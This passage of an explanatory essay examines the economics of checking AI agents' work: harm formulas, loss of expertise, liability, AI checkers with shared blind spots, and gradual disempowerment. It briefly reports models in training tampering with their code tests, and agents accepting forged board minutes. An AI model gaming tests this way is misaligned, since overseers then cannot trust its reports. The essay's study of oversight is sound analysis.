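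In this model, the harm is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share nobody verifies and by the degree to which agents have drifted from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 60% of it, and the drift is 10%, the harm is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 units. If the work doubles, people verify only 40%, and the drift stays at 10%, the harm triples to 120 units.

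The evidence that firms already behave this way is mixed. The software firms slowed by code reviews were still checking the code. But Catalini and colleagues also cite reports from Google's DORA research team that companies using more AI delivered software less reliably, even as their developers felt more productive. That is only a correlation, and companies that adopt AI quickly may take more risks in general.

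### Fewer juniors and copied experts

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder because people become experts by doing routine work, which is what agents take over first. In the simplest version of their theory, expertise grows with the time people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and shrinks as people forget, retire or fall behind. It eventually settles at:

long-run expertise = (routine work + practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss

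If people spend half their time on routine work and a twentieth of all expertise disappears each year, expertise settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10, the score of the expert who checked the drain. If agents then take over 80% of the routine work, expertise falls toward 2. After ten years it is about 6.9, and the firm can afford to check only tasks whose errors show within 34 hours, down from 50. In the long run, that limit falls to 10 hours. Rising wages could make this worse, because an expert who is twice as good but earns four times as much costs twice as much per check.

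Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced tasks instead of helping people do them. This finding fits the theory, as does the case of the accountants who lost their understanding of fixed assets, but it shows only that fewer young people have these jobs. It will take years to find out whether young people become worse experts as a result. Some may learn in other ways, as surgical trainees did when they found unofficial ways to learn after robot-assisted operations gave them less practice.

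The other threat comes from the experts' own work, because a firm can use their corrections of one agent to train the next. In the first example, the agent cost $120 and lost the job to a person who charged $100. If experts' corrections raise private knowledge from 5 to 10, the agent costs 12,000 ÷ (5 × 25), or $96, and wins the job without extra computing power. An expert who refuses to help gains little, since a colleague will probably accept the fee.

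A record of past mistakes can teach an agent to do the work, but it can also help a checker find the next mistake, and Catalini and colleagues themselves advise firms to collect such records for checking. It is therefore less obvious that these records widen the gap between the cost of doing the work and the cost of checking it. The gap widens only if the cost of doing the work falls faster, which they assume more than they show.

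### Liability and public investment

Each part of the verification formula suggests a remedy. The firm could shorten the wait by putting sensors in the drain. If they revealed a flaw within 40 hours, verification would cost $400, which is within the budget. Simulated practice could replace lost routine work, much as flight simulators train pilots. In the example, people would need to spend 40% of their time on simulated practice to replace that work fully and keep expertise at 10.

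Catalini and colleagues want deployers to pay for the harm they cause, through strict liability, compulsory insurance or financial guarantees that grow with the potential damage. They expect this to make firms spend more on checking. In the drain example, however, a fully liable firm would face an average cost of $5,010 for the unchecked agent and go back to the $3,000 engineer. It would check the agent's work only if checking cost less than $2,990. Going back to the engineer is still a good result, but it means less automation, which the economists consider a futile goal.

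They also want governments to pay for things that help everyone check AI work, such as public registers of failures, shared test data, common formats for audit records, and independent experts who try to break widely used systems. Firms will do too little of this on their own, because a firm that investigates a new kind of failure bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit. A public register of failures might have helped PocketOS, since another Railway customer had already lost a database in the same way.

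Some of the other proposals need more care. One would give legal protection to systems with independent audits, strong records and a way to reverse mistakes. This would encourage good design, but it could also leave victims without compensation when an approved system fails. Another is to use blockchains to keep records that nobody can alter. Such a record can prove who ordered the drain and which model designed it, but not that the drain will work.

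Finally, firms could limit agents' work to what they can supervise. Suppose a firm accepts at most 40 units of harm. If the share of work it verifies falls from 60% to 40%, it would have to cut its agents' work from 1,000 units to about 667. Catalini and colleagues want agents to fall back on a cautious default where nobody can check the result.

### Whether human time is the limit

Some work is very hard to do but easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples, because people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. When a program can check the work, the cost of checking no longer depends on an expert's wage.

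Their theory deals with this by definition. Once a program can carry out a check, they count it as ordinary work, and only what remains counts as human verification. This makes it almost automatically true that human time limits verification. They don't estimate how much remains, which is the important question, and the data for an estimate may not exist yet. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable worldwide figures on delegated AI tasks, human overrides and the completeness of audit logs are not yet available.

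Automated checks will always leave something unchecked, because a program can check only what somebody has specified. It can prove that an order system never spends more than $200, but not that the owner wanted 40 bolts instead of 40 boxes. Agents can also cheat on checks. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which models in training learned to tamper with the tests of their code instead of fixing the code. The researchers noticed because another model was reading the reasoning of the models in training.

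That experiment is also evidence that AI can check AI. The economists call such checking an illusion, and worry that two similar models will miss the same mistakes. In their equations, a penalty for shared errors makes agents drift from people's intentions much faster, but the economists assume the size of this penalty rather than measuring it.

Suppose agents get 200 of 10,000 tasks wrong, and each AI checker finds 90% of the errors it can recognize. Assume also that the checkers miss recognizable errors independently of one another.

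| AI checkers | Errors left if they can recognize all of them | Errors left if they can't recognize half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| One | 20 | 110 |
| Two | 2 | 101 |

When the checkers share blind spots, the first still removes nearly half the errors, but the second removes almost no more. So a flawed AI checker is better than none, provided the firm doesn't trust it too much. If the firm believes that only 20 errors remain, dismisses its human reviewers and gives the agents ten times as much work, it will have 1,100 errors.

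Results from real agents support both sides. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so insisting on a human for that task would have been a mistake. But Claudius and its AI boss, which ran on the same model, both accepted forged board minutes. Using models from different developers may not solve this, since all seven models in Andon Labs' hiring replays favored the same doubtful applicant.

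A rule that at least one referee had to answer stopped that hire. A checker that can get new information, from a phone call or a sensor, is more likely to catch a shared mistake than one that rereads the same file.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if agents did exactly what their owners wanted and somebody verified every result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People visibly influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is easier to overlook because every society so far has had that need.

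A government that raises $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages loses $8 if a policy drives away a tenth of its workers. If AI companies pay $90 of every $100 and wages supply only $10, the same policy costs it $1. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Automated police and armies would remove another restraint on governments, since human officers can refuse an order.

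If governments taxed AI-run companies and shared out the money, as supporters of such companies suggest, people would depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. This is a serious objection to treating redistribution as a simple solution. Redistribution might still be the best available policy, but it would make it more important for citizens to keep control of the government.

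This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that requires close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that requires it may fear falling behind its rivals. At first, people might become richer while having less say. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, people could eventually be unable to afford land, energy and other necessities that AI-run businesses also bid for.

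Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that oil never replaced Norway's voters, officials and soldiers, as AI might. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

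They do suggest measuring it, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Some of the spending data might be fairly easy to collect. Google's payment protocol, for example, already includes a signal to the bank when an agent was involved in a purchase.

### Slow adoption and work as control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had rearranged buildings, jobs and training around them, about 40 years after Edison's first power station.

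They distinguish progress in AI itself from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

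The 2024 figures are old, and agents such as Meta's Muse have spread quickly since then. But Naam's estimates for OpenAI and Google suggest that the gap between tests and ordinary work persists. *AI is not normal technology* objects to the reasoning more than the numbers. It argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan has since stated the limits of his view more openly. The abstract for his talk in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026) calls the automation of most mental work a possibility "worth taking seriously." According to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued in July that his framework holds unless there is a sudden break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

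Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Catalini and colleagues that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, but they disagree about whether caution will slow deployment. Both may be right about different industries. A hospital has reasons to wait because regulators oversee it and its patients can sue. Nothing comparable stops a small firm from giving an agent its database password, especially when its customers will bear much of the loss. Slow adoption also does little for the supply of experts. If adoption takes 30 years, a generation could finish its career without the routine work that trained the previous one.

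Narayanan expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says people will keep the tasks between those, such as working out what to do next, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. That work could be interesting, but Fortune reports that he also worries about "janitorial work," in which AI does most of the thinking and people take the blame for its failures. He calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

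The wholesaler's clerk could easily end up in that position, with her name on the record for every bad payment she missed. Narayanan says this isn't inevitable. The wholesaler could give her the authority to stop the agent and accept responsibility for the mistakes she had no real chance of catching.
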